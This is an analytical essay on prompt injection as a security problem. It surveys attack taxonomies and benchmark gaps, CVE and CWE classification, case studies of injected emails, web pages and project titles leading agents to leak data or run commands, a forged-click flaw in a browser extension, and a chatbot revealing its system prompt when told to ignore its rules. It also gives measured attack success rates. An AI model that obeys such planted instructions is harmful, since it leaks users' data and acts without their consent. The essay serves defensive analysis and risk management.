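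The constructions look less settled when attacks are sorted more finely. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a taxonomy of 507 narrow categories. In the second half of 2023, 26.9% of newly reported attacks added something to the taxonomy, and the share has since settled at about 18%. The true rate is uncertain because the extraction was more likely to miss obscure attacks. Jailbreaking also dominates the collection.

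Some attacks that seem new are existing ones under new names. GCG, an automated method for finding strings that defeat a model's safety training, appears under 29 names in the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected. Still, the two taxonomies don't contradict each other. Iyer and colleagues could count a new cipher as a new category, while Damianakis and Psounis could count it as another case of obfuscation. The difference matters to anyone who builds filters, because a filter that decodes existing ciphers may not decode a new one.

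### Why nobody can list the wordings

A modern model's vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens, or 10^5. An attacker who writes 50 tokens, which is only a few sentences, has 10^5 choices at each position. The number of possible strings is therefore

(10^5)^50 = 10^250

Damianakis and Psounis use this estimate to show that no tester can search the whole space by brute force. Their collection, one of the largest public ones, has fewer than 10^6 entries. The estimate doesn't measure how many attacks work, though, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish.

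The number of ways to write a single attack matters more. Suppose a hostile email contains ten phrases, and the attacker can word each one in five ways without changing its meaning. The email then has 5^10, or almost 9.8 million, possible versions. Many may fail, but a filter based on a list of forbidden phrases would have to anticipate every version that works. David C advises developers to be wary of such lists because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

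A large public competition gives some evidence on whether attackers run out of wordings that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email, and let the participant write part of the material the agent read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with some successes against every model.

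For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. If participants had been using up a small stock of working texts, the line should have flattened. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could resubmit a good attack with small changes, and the 8,648 successes certainly represent fewer than 8,648 separate ideas. Dziemian and colleagues also found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, as one would expect if many of the attacks were rewordings of a few constructions.

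### What the benchmarks leave out

Testers who can't try every wording could try several from each class, but the benchmarks they commonly use for agents don't cover every class. Damianakis and Psounis counted a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates used it. By that measure, InjecAgent and ASB, two widely used sets of simulated agent tasks, cover only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and AgentDyn add social engineering and a few obfuscated templates. None of the four has a template that uses scenario framing. A product that does well on one of these benchmarks has shown resistance to between two and four classes of construction.

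Attackers who face a defence favour different techniques from those common in benchmarks. The 4,000 competition templates in PIAtlas come from LLMail-Inject, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their texts after seeing how its defences responded. Those defences included filters trained to spot injections and a second model that acted as a judge. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition templates and 5% of the benchmark templates, structural spoofing in 76% and 35%, and social engineering in 67% and 29%. Scenario framing was less common in the competition templates, at 4% compared with 14% in the benchmarks.

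The gap in obfuscation remained after the researchers used the human labels to correct for labelling errors, with shares of 63% and 5%. The gap is also plausible because disguising a request is an obvious thing to try against a filter. But the result rests on one competition, and the sample overrepresents submissions that got the assistant to call its email tool. It also describes what people tried, and most attempts in the full competition failed. Damianakis and Psounis want others to repeat the comparison elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

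The data have other limits too. Only one person checked the labels, so nobody knows how often two people would agree on them. English is overrepresented in the collection, and the largest known set of attempts, more than 40 million from a game called Gandalf, remains private. There are few incidents, and most involve products connected to tools. The class frequencies don't measure how often criminals use a construction or how much damage it does.

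Other researchers have found similar gaps by sorting attacks in different ways. Iyer and colleagues drew up a grid of 24 combinations of target and technique, and found that three leading benchmarks covered at most six of them. None of the three tested attacks meant to slow a service down or run up its costs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 attack papers and found that 14 used automated search to produce the hostile text, while researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten templates. Wang and colleagues think this mismatch creates a "false sense of security".

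Chang and colleagues tested how much a benchmark can miss. They took 40 AgentDojo cases in which GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had completed every user's task and obeyed none of the injections. They then had another model rewrite each case so that the injection stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Such an injection might change the total on an invoice, but only if the user asks about that invoice. Luna failed on seven of the 40 rewritten cases (17.5%).

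One added defence, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task, did slightly worse than no defence, with a 20% failure rate. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading outside data, cut the failure rate to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. Forty cases are too few to rank the defences, but they do show that a score of zero on a benchmark can result from the choice of cases.

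Damianakis and Psounis report a preliminary result in the same direction. Their attack software used the six classes to refine AgentDojo's injections against recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, and succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks. The software was given the user's task, which a real attacker often wouldn't know. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet published exact figures.

### Whether a given product is exposed

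A company can't determine from hostile texts whether its own assistant is exposed, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a proper instruction in another. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the assistant should only mention that line. If the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report. Likewise, a request for confidential details about a share offering may be normal from a colleague and hostile from a stranger.

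The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the model. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so a buyer can't judge resistance from general ability. These rates don't predict those in real products, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Both models have since had successors.

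Products also change while customers are using them. Slack AI began to read uploaded files on the day PromptArmor reported the flaw in it, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers. Both changed every customer's exposure without customers doing anything. A vendor can know about such changes in advance, but it still can't be sure how its model will respond to wordings that nobody has tried.

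Testing is of limited help because a single success proves that a product is exposed, while failed attempts prove little. Suppose each wording a tester tries has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the rate for the most resistant model in the competition. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is then about 61% (0.995^100). Most testers who stopped there would find nothing, but an attacker who kept going would probably succeed within a few hundred more attempts.

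### Who knows what

In December 2025, David C wrote for the NCSC that prompt injection "isn't well understood", even by experienced web developers. But six months later, Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, told a London audience that AI and security practitioners have long known about the problem, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

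Fogel and David C can both be right, because they are talking about different people and different kinds of knowledge. Fogel meant specialists, who know that the attack exists and roughly how it works. David C meant the much larger group of people who now build products on language models. Many of them will have heard of prompt injection, which OWASP puts at the top of its list, without knowing what it means for their own designs.

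David C finds that even security professionals often mistakenly think prompt injection is similar to SQL injection. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a user's text from ever running as a command. Someone who expects an equivalent for language models may buy a filter, assume it solves the problem, and give the assistant full access to the mailbox. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe developers making a similar error by relying on the model's judgement to enforce limits that the surrounding software should enforce.

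The evidence for this gap is thin. David C bases his view of security professionals on conversations, not a survey, and acknowledges in the same post that many courses on building AI systems now cover prompt injection. The incidents give the gap some support. Slack at first defended its search as intended behaviour, and Superhuman's email assistant was vulnerable to the approved-image-address trick that Aim Labs had already made public with EchoLeak.

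Ignorance doesn't explain every case. Microsoft already had spotlighting when Manifold Security found the Azure DevOps flaw, but used it inconsistently. Fogel attributes this to most organisations deploying agents faster than they can govern them. Familiar controls can also backfire. According to Poireault's account of the talk, a list of pre-approved commands made some attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run everything they needed.

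An attacker needs less knowledge than a defender. The routes and constructions are public, the attacker needs only one wording that works, and they can test whether a product is exposed by attempting an injection. These attempts may leave traces, so David C recommends that developers log failed tool calls and respond to them.

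## Known attack surface versus specific exploitable bug

A company can know every route into its AI assistant and still have no specific bug to fix. Security engineers use four terms for how specific a known problem is, and much of the argument about prompt injection comes from using one term in place of another. GitLab, a platform where teams store code and track work, is a good example because its AI features read text from many users.

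- The *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can supply input to a system, whether or not anyone has found a way to exploit them. In GitLab it includes any text that one user can write and an AI feature may read, such as a bug report or a proposed code change.
- A *weakness* is a general type of flaw that can occur in many products. GitLab's AI features build prompts partly from other people's text, and the model may fail to tell that text from its instructions.
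- A *vulnerability* is a weakness present in a particular product and version, where an attacker can exploit it. In GitLab 19.2.0, a user could get information from projects they had no right to see by way of the AI code review.
- An *exploit* is a concrete input or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Here it would be the exact text that the attacker submits for review, plus the steps for collecting what leaks.

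GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public database of software flaws, lists this vulnerability as CVE-2026-15077. A GitLab employee found it, and GitLab disclosed it on 29 July 2026 with fixes in versions 19.1.3 and 19.2.1.

A customer who installed 19.2.1 that day no longer had the vulnerability. But the attack surface was the same, since an AI reviewer has to read other people's code, and the weakness remained too. In October GitLab disclosed CVE-2026-96893, which let a user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands in someone else's name. According to GCVE, it affected every version from 19.1 up to, but not including, 19.2.8, so the customer who installed 19.2.1 in July had this vulnerability all along. GCVE also lists a GitLab vulnerability from February 2025, CVE-2024-3303, through which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private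 issue. GitLab has fixed all three, but another would not be surprising, because its AI features still read text from people the user has no reason to trust.

### Two public registers

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), without tying them to any product. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists vulnerabilities in named products, such as the three in GitLab. A CVE record normally gives the affected versions, a severity score out of 10, and the CWE number of the underlying weakness.

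The organisation that issues a CVE number usually chooses the CWE number as well. GitLab, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM issue CVE numbers for their own products, while companies such as VulnCheck issue them for flaws in other people's software. They don't all choose CWE numbers in the same way, which makes prompt injections harder to count.

### CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection

MITRE published CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in November 2024, more than two years after Willison named the attack. The entry describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from developer instructions. It lists "prompt injection" as an alternative term, but notes that the term names the attack, which may also exploit other weaknesses.

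MITRE places CWE-1427 under CWE-77, command injection. In an ordinary command injection, text that should be data contains characters with a special meaning, such as a semicolon that ends one command and starts another. A developer can list those characters and neutralise them. English has no such list because any sentence can be an instruction.

The example in MITRE's entry shows when neutralisation works. A small program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and the user supplies their numbers. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem about a parrot to one of the numbers, and the chatbot writes the poem. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because valid input has a very narrow form, which an email does not. MITRE's entry rates sanitising user input as highly effective without separating the two situations, so the rating fits the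 small program but would mislead somebody building an email assistant.

The entry also advises people who assign CWE numbers to check that the fault lies in how the product constructs the prompt. The root cause might be a different weakness in cases of jailbreaking, or if the real problem is that the product used a third-party source it should never have trusted, as may happen in indirect injection. The guidance on third-party sources is hard to reconcile with the entry's description, which warns that outside sources such as Wikipedia may be malicious. It is also a strange exclusion because indirect injection accounts for most of the serious incidents.

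People who file records don't always follow the guidance. VulnCheck used CWE-1427 for flaws in two open-source agents, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, and put "indirect prompt injection" in both titles. In each case, a web page could lead the agent to run commands that required no approval.

Another new MITRE entry, CWE-1426, complicates the choice because it covers products that fail to check a generative AI component's output. Suppose hostile text enters a prompt, the model writes a command, and the product runs it unchecked. One person might file this under CWE-1427 because of the prompt, another under CWE-1426 because of the unchecked output, and a third under CWE-78, the entry for operating-system command injection. Each choice would be reasonable because each entry describes a different part of the same pathway.

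### Why 32 records don't measure the problem

*CWE-1427*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), listed only 32 CVE records citing that weakness in early December 2026. GCVE had shown 19 in mid-October. Neither count reliably indicates how common prompt injection is.

Some of the 32 records don't belong there. CVE-2026-124158 concerns IBM i, an operating system for business servers. One of its programs calls a library without specifying the library's exact location, so a user could run their own code with administrator rights. The record contains no mention of a language model. Another record describes a similar flaw in an installer from Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment. Both look like typing errors, because CWE-427, one digit shorter, is the entry for programs that search for their components in unsafe places. These two were among the ten newest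 records, so the error rate isn't trivial.

Many more records are missing. EchoLeak, the best-known prompt injection, isn't among the 32. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it under CWE-74, a broad entry for injection of any kind. Another copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711*, preserves the change history and shows that EchoLeak was under CWE-77 until 20 February 2026. CWE-1427 had existed for more than a year by then, but Microsoft's record moved to a broader category instead. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) puts another critical flaw, which could let an attacker extract data from Copilot, under CWE-77.

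*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in open-source software. The researchers collected 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned LLM-related components and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. They removed those about unrelated software, leaving 260, and read a random sample of 100. Eighteen involved prompt injection, and these were most often labelled CWE-77 and CWE-79 (malicious scripts in web pages). The advisories had no field to show that a language model was involved, so the researchers had to work it out by hand.

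If the sample is representative, about 47 of the 260 advisories (18%) involved prompt injection. That is more than the 32 CVE records that cite CWE-1427, even though the advisories cover only one year of open-source software. The comparison is rough because not every advisory has a CVE record, but it suggests that the true number of published cases is well above 32.

Counting every flaw in AI software would overstate the risk of prompt injection. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities associated with 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reviewed them and found only 41 that required some action by a language model to exploit. Nearly all the rest were ordinary flaws, for example in how a program opens a file. Even among the 41, about two thirds had one of four older CWE numbers for injection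 or code execution.

A count also gives every record the same weight, even though Microsoft 365 Copilot is used in offices worldwide and MoviePilot, which has a record under CWE-1427, is an open-source hobby program for managing films. Severity scores don't correct for this, and some are odd. CVE-2026-4399, in which a customer-service chatbot called Millie could be made to answer questions outside its intended subject, scored 8.7. CVE-2026-123498, in which a project title in the task manager Vikunja could make a developer's coding agent run commands, scored 2.1 on the same scale. The attacker needed write access to the project, which explains only part of the difference.

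Finally, a flaw enters the register only if somebody finds it, reports it and gets a number for it. The register is useful for checking whether a particular product needs an update, but it is not a survey of the flaws that exist.

### A test for a specific bug

Three questions help to decide whether a report describes a specific bug or only restates the weakness:

- Is there an affected version?
- Is there a reproducible condition, meaning a setup in which someone else can make the attack work?
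- Is there a change that ends it?

The GitLab flaws are specific exploitable bugs because they affect particular versions, occur in a specified setup, and can be fixed by a known change. The complaint that AI browsers may obey text on web pages is true, but it describes a weakness and an attack surface. It applies to every version of every such browser, specifies no setup, and has no known fix.

The CVE Program, which runs the register, now asks AI companies similar questions. Their models can find vulnerabilities in other people's software faster than the register can process them. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let these companies issue CVE numbers if they provide reproducible evidence, information on the affected versions, a CWE number and, where feasible, a proposed fix. They must not issue a number when an attack works only in an unsupported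 setup or one with no real relevance to security. The pilot covers all kinds of vulnerability, but its requirements suit prompt injection well.

A bug in an ordinary program usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, while a prompt injection against a language model may work once in five attempts. MITRE therefore advises testers to run the same case several times and to test again whenever the model changes.

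How many times depends on how often the attack worked in the first place. Suppose it succeeded in 20% of attempts before a fix, and afterwards it fails 20 times in a row. If the fix had done nothing, and the attempts are independent, the chance of that result would be

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

so the fix probably helped. If the attack had worked only 2% of the time, 20 failures would mean almost nothing, and it would take about 150 in a row to bring the same chance below 5%.

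A useful report of a prompt injection states the success rate and the conditions under which the tester measured it. Even then, the result applies only to the wording tested.

The clearest fixes are in ordinary software. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for building agents, had a tool that asks a person for consent before running commands. The model could set the option that skipped this step, so a hostile prompt could get it to bypass consent. Amazon fixed this in August 2026. Three weeks later it fixed a similar flaw in a tool that runs Python code, and in October it fixed one that let a prompt turn off the feature that hides passwords and keys. MoviePilot had the same design flaw, which let its agent mark a dangerous command as already confirmed.

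Each of these flaws has an affected version and a reproducible condition. The obvious fix is to put the option where the model can't reach it, which works even if the model readily obeys hostile text. A developer who treated them all as "prompt injection, unsolved" would have missed this easy fix.

### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's browser extension, which can read pages and act for the user. A flaw called ClaudeBleed had let other extensions send it their own prompts. In May 2026, Anthropic restricted those extensions to nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail, opening Google Docs and changing sales leads in Salesforce.

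Anthropic's extension waits for the user's click before it starts one of these tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension never checked whether the click was real. Another extension could forge one with six lines of code. Browsers mark clicks that come from software, but TechRadar reports that Anthropic's extension didn't check for the mark.

By default, the user had to approve the task in a dialogue box, and the flaw scored 7.7 for severity. The score rose to 9.6 for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because the task then ran without approval. Manifold Security told Anthropic about the flaw on 21 May, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80, eight versions later, and found that the flaw was still there. Anthropic had not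 released a patch by 14 July.

This is a specific bug. It has an affected version, anyone with a second extension that can access claude.ai can reproduce it, and checking the browser's mark would prevent the forgery.

The bug also isn't a prompt injection, because the attacker supplies no text for the model to obey. The nine prompts are Anthropic's own, and Claude carries out a legitimate instruction that the user never gave. Programmers were forgetting to verify clicks long before language models existed, but the AI makes the mistake more damaging here because this click opens a mailbox.

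Constantin presents the case as one of four July attacks on AI agents that share a single flaw. This is a fair warning about giving agents access to private accounts, but the claim of a shared flaw could mislead readers into thinking that the forged click is as hard to fix as prompt injection.

### Kiro Web and the choice of model

Kiro Web, Amazon's browser-based coding product, is a harder case. Amazon disclosed CVE-2026-136267 on 25 November 2026. Kiro Web didn't properly clean content that mixed data with markup, the code that controls how a page looks and behaves. If the agent repeated an attacker's crafted content to the user, the attacker could run commands in the user's online workspace.

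CIRCL's copy of the record adds the unusual condition that the attack worked "in combination with agents running specific models", such as DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, two versions of MiniMax and Qwen3-coder-next. The flaw thus depended on both software that mishandled the markup and a model that would repeat it in a harmful form. If two customers used the same Kiro Web on the same day but picked different models, one could be exposed and the other perhaps not.

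Amazon identified the affected version by dates, 18 May to 30 October 2026, in place of a version number, because customers of a hosted service don't install numbered releases. That is more helpful than the record for EchoLeak, also a hosted service, which has only a dash for the version. The reproducible condition is less complete because the record lists the models only as examples, so a customer who used another model can't tell whether they were exposed. Amazon reports that it has fixed the problem and that customers don't need to do anything, but doesn't say what it changed.

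Kiro Web passes the test, with a reservation about the models. Most security teams keep a list of their company's software and versions, and they would need to add which model each agent ran. Amazon gave the record both CWE-78, for the command that ran, and CWE-1427, for the prompt. That seems the most sensible way to file such a case, since people can find it under either heading.

### A chatbot that reveals its system prompt

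Users have coaxed chatbots into revealing their system prompts since 2022, and one such case now has a CVE number. In CVE-2026-126767, a user of REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, could get its chat assistant to disclose its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its rules. According to the record, the flaw is of medium severity, and the instructions would help an attacker write further injections.

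Versions up to 1.0.0 are affected, the record lists no fixed version, and a public demonstration exists. The problem is hard to eliminate. A developer can tell the model to keep its instructions secret, but an attacker can override that instruction too.

An example in MITRE's entry unintentionally illustrates this. A joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE suggests a longer system prompt that forbids any mention of the token, and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". Such warnings already failed in Goodside's tests of GPT-3, and MITRE later recommends the sounder remedy of keeping secrets out of the prompt.

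With that remedy, the chatbot can still reveal its prompt, but doing so is harmless. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise hold that the impact depends on what the prompt contains, and that developers should treat the prompt as configuration that someone may recover. If a prompt holds a password, the bug is that the password is there, and moving it fixes the problem. If the prompt holds only advice on tone, there is little to fix, and a CVE record would mostly create work for the people who have to read it. REMS falls between these cases because its prompt contained internal instructions for running the system but, as far as the record shows, no credentials.

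The Millie chatbot has the same problem, and its record also contradicts itself. It lists version 3.6.0 both as affected and as the version that fixes the flaw, so a customer on 3.6.0 can't tell from the record whether they are safe.

### Is prompt injection a weakness or a vulnerability?

Some security specialists object to calling prompt injection a vulnerability because it affects nearly every product that gives outside text to a language model. A CVE record for it would not identify a specific product or an update to install, so they argue that it belongs only in CWE.

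NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should receive a CVE. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is particular to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no in almost every case. In its view, a model that follows a hostile prompt is working as designed, and the fault lies with the application that exposed it without enough control. It compares the model to a database in an SQL injection, where the database runs the query correctly and the website is to blame for passing it on.

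NVIDIA allows one possible exception. If an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a hidden trigger, that particular weights file is defective, and a CVE number could warn people not to use it.

The argument about where to make repairs is persuasive. Amazon fixed Strands and Kiro Web by changing the products, without waiting for a better model. But the comparison with databases overstates what application developers can do. The developer of an email assistant has nothing like the parameterised queries that protect a database, and can only limit what the assistant may do once an injection succeeds.

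NVIDIA also overstates how similar models are. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against one leading model as against another, and the Kiro Web record lists particular models. Customers would benefit from knowing about such differences. A CVE record may be the wrong place to publish them, since there would be no patched version to install, but the information goes beyond the general point that all models are vulnerable.

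People who call prompt injection a vulnerability can reply that a deployed product with a working attack meets the usual definition. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or accidentally trigger. NVIDIA's own summary of CVE policy defines it as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak appears to meet both definitions, since it let a stranger read a company's private data.

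The 41 cases from Ma and colleagues support this reply. An attacker can exploit them only through the language model, yet the researchers could identify an affected version and a fixed version for each one. The cases were also rated more severe than other flaws in AI software, with just over half classed as critical.

But such flaws are harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested five automated repair agents on them, each with four different models. Sixteen of the 20 combinations fixed none of the flaws in at least one category, such as agents that take harmful actions. About 72% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. For instance, a patch that stops an agent from running any commands would pass the security tests but fail the tests of normal function.

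The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Prompt injection in general exploits a weakness, while EchoLeak was a specific vulnerability, just as SQL injection is a type of flaw that a particular website can have. They disagree about products where an attack works and no known change ends it. Suppose an email assistant obeys a certain hostile message once in 200 attempts, and after more training once in 400. The flaw is measurable and affects an identifiable version, but the vendor can't honestly close the report because the attack still works. Some vendors treat such findings as known limitations, and their bug bounty rules differ on whether to pay for them.

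The definition of a vulnerability supports the researcher who reports a prompt injection pathway as one. A flaw that is hard to fix is still a vulnerability, and an assistant that forwards a user's mail exposes it whether or not a fix exists. Without a fix, waiting for an update won't help customers, so they have to remove the assistant's permission to send mail or accept that it will occasionally send the wrong thing.

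## The argument for treating prompt injection as a class of risk

A company that removes its assistant's permission to send mail is protected from every hostile email that tries to make the assistant send something out, including future ones. If the company only filters out the email in the latest bug report, a reworded version may get through. This is the reason to treat prompt injection as a *class of risk*, a group of possible harms that share a cause and that an organisation manages together because removing one harm doesn't remove the cause.

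The argument has four premises:

1. Current language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.
2. Nobody can exhaust the possible wordings of an attack.
3. Blocking one wording therefore leaves the cause in place.
4. The product's permissions limit the harm, whatever the wording.

Developers and customers should therefore manage the risk as a whole and accept that some of it, the *residual risk*, will remain after all the chosen safeguards are in place.

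The security writer Bruce Schneier made an early version of this argument in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but related tricks kept appearing because commands to the telephone switch travelled along the same path as the voices. The tricks stopped working in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier sees the same flaw in language models. Individual attacks are easy to prevent once they are public, but there is "no way to block them as a class".

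David C, writing for the NCSC in December 2025, concluded that security teams should expect a residual risk that no product or appliance can remove, and should manage it through how they design, build and operate the system. If a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into an SQL command that looks up their orders. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name changes the command, and the database may return everybody's orders.

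A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database has already fixed the command's structure, so nothing the customer types can change it. The database treats the fragment as a customer's name and searches for it.

The model behind an email assistant computes each token from the system prompt, the user's request and the email together, and no earlier step determines which of them contain commands. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for suspicious text. Because the model has no built-in distinction between commands and data, these measures lower the chance of an injection but don't rule it out.

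David C recommends thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. For example, a shared program might be able to write to a company's billing records. A user who isn't allowed to change them asks the program to save its output under the billing file's name, and the program overwrites the file. The fix is to check, before each write, whether the requesting user has the right to write to that file.

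An email assistant can't make the same check so easily, because a tool call carries no record of who asked for it. The model generates the call from a context that contains text from both the user and the stranger who wrote the email. That is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course, but without an equally good fix.

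### Measured success rates in 2026

A model might learn to ignore instructions in data so reliably that the missing boundary hardly matters. The best evidence on this comes from system cards, which are AI companies' published reports on their tests of new models, and from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents.

Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks from those competitions. The version in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked against several models. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against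 most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against injection. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had such safeguards.

An earlier version of the benchmark covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been

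1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 38%

The gap suggests that failures cluster in certain scenarios, so calculations that assume attempts are independent can overstate how much an attacker gains by trying repeatedly.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's indirect tests but the least resistant in Gray Swan's, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, so a buyer's ranking of the models would depend on which test they saw.

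Fixed sets of attacks also make a model look more secure than it is, because a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attack texts through practice. The table shows in how many scenarios at least one attack succeeded. The browser test instead used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

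| Model | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards against injection | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Browsing the web | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, original Shade attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
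| Opus 5 | Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The safeguards helped more than the last column suggests. In the stronger coding test, they cut the share of single attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. But an attacker who could keep trying still got through almost everywhere.

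Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target. Making 200 attempts could well attract attention, too. That is fair, but anyone can buy the same coding tool and practise on it in private.

The figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's products pass a request to that model when a filter flags it as related to hacking. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and Opus 4.8 handled every request that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The filter may have diverted the attacks that would have worked on Fable 5.1, so this result doesn't show that the model is immune. The distinction hardly matters to a customer,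 because the product includes both models.

The absence of successful attacks in browsing attracted the most attention. Opus 5 had already achieved the same result in 129 scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Both results depended on "auto mode", which adds one layer around the model to scan incoming material for hidden instructions and another to block dangerous tool calls. Without these layers, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time.

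Zero successes in 110 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't show that the attacks would always fail. The scenarios weren't a random sample of the hostile pages an agent might meet, and nobody had adapted the attacks to the new safeguards. Even with a random sample, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding on up to about 2.7% of such pages, at the 95% confidence level.

Earlier tests show how much the attacker matters. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model operated a computer through its screen. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%, in a similar test. The trend was the opposite in coding. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts, but by September a better-trained attacker could succeed against newer models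 in nearly every coding scenario. The February coding result evidently reflected the attacks used more than the security of coding agents.

The first premise therefore holds only as a claim about enforcement. The best models tell instructions from data nearly all the time on familiar attacks. Model makers also improve their models quickly, and Anthropic had released a successor to Fable 5.1 by 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But models learn to make this distinction, so unlike a parameterised query, they have a failure rate that depends on who is attacking.

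### Wordings and routes

The second premise is hard to dispute, since even a short attack can be worded in many ways. But it doesn't rule out training as a defence, because a model trained on some attacks can also resist attacks that weren't in its training data.

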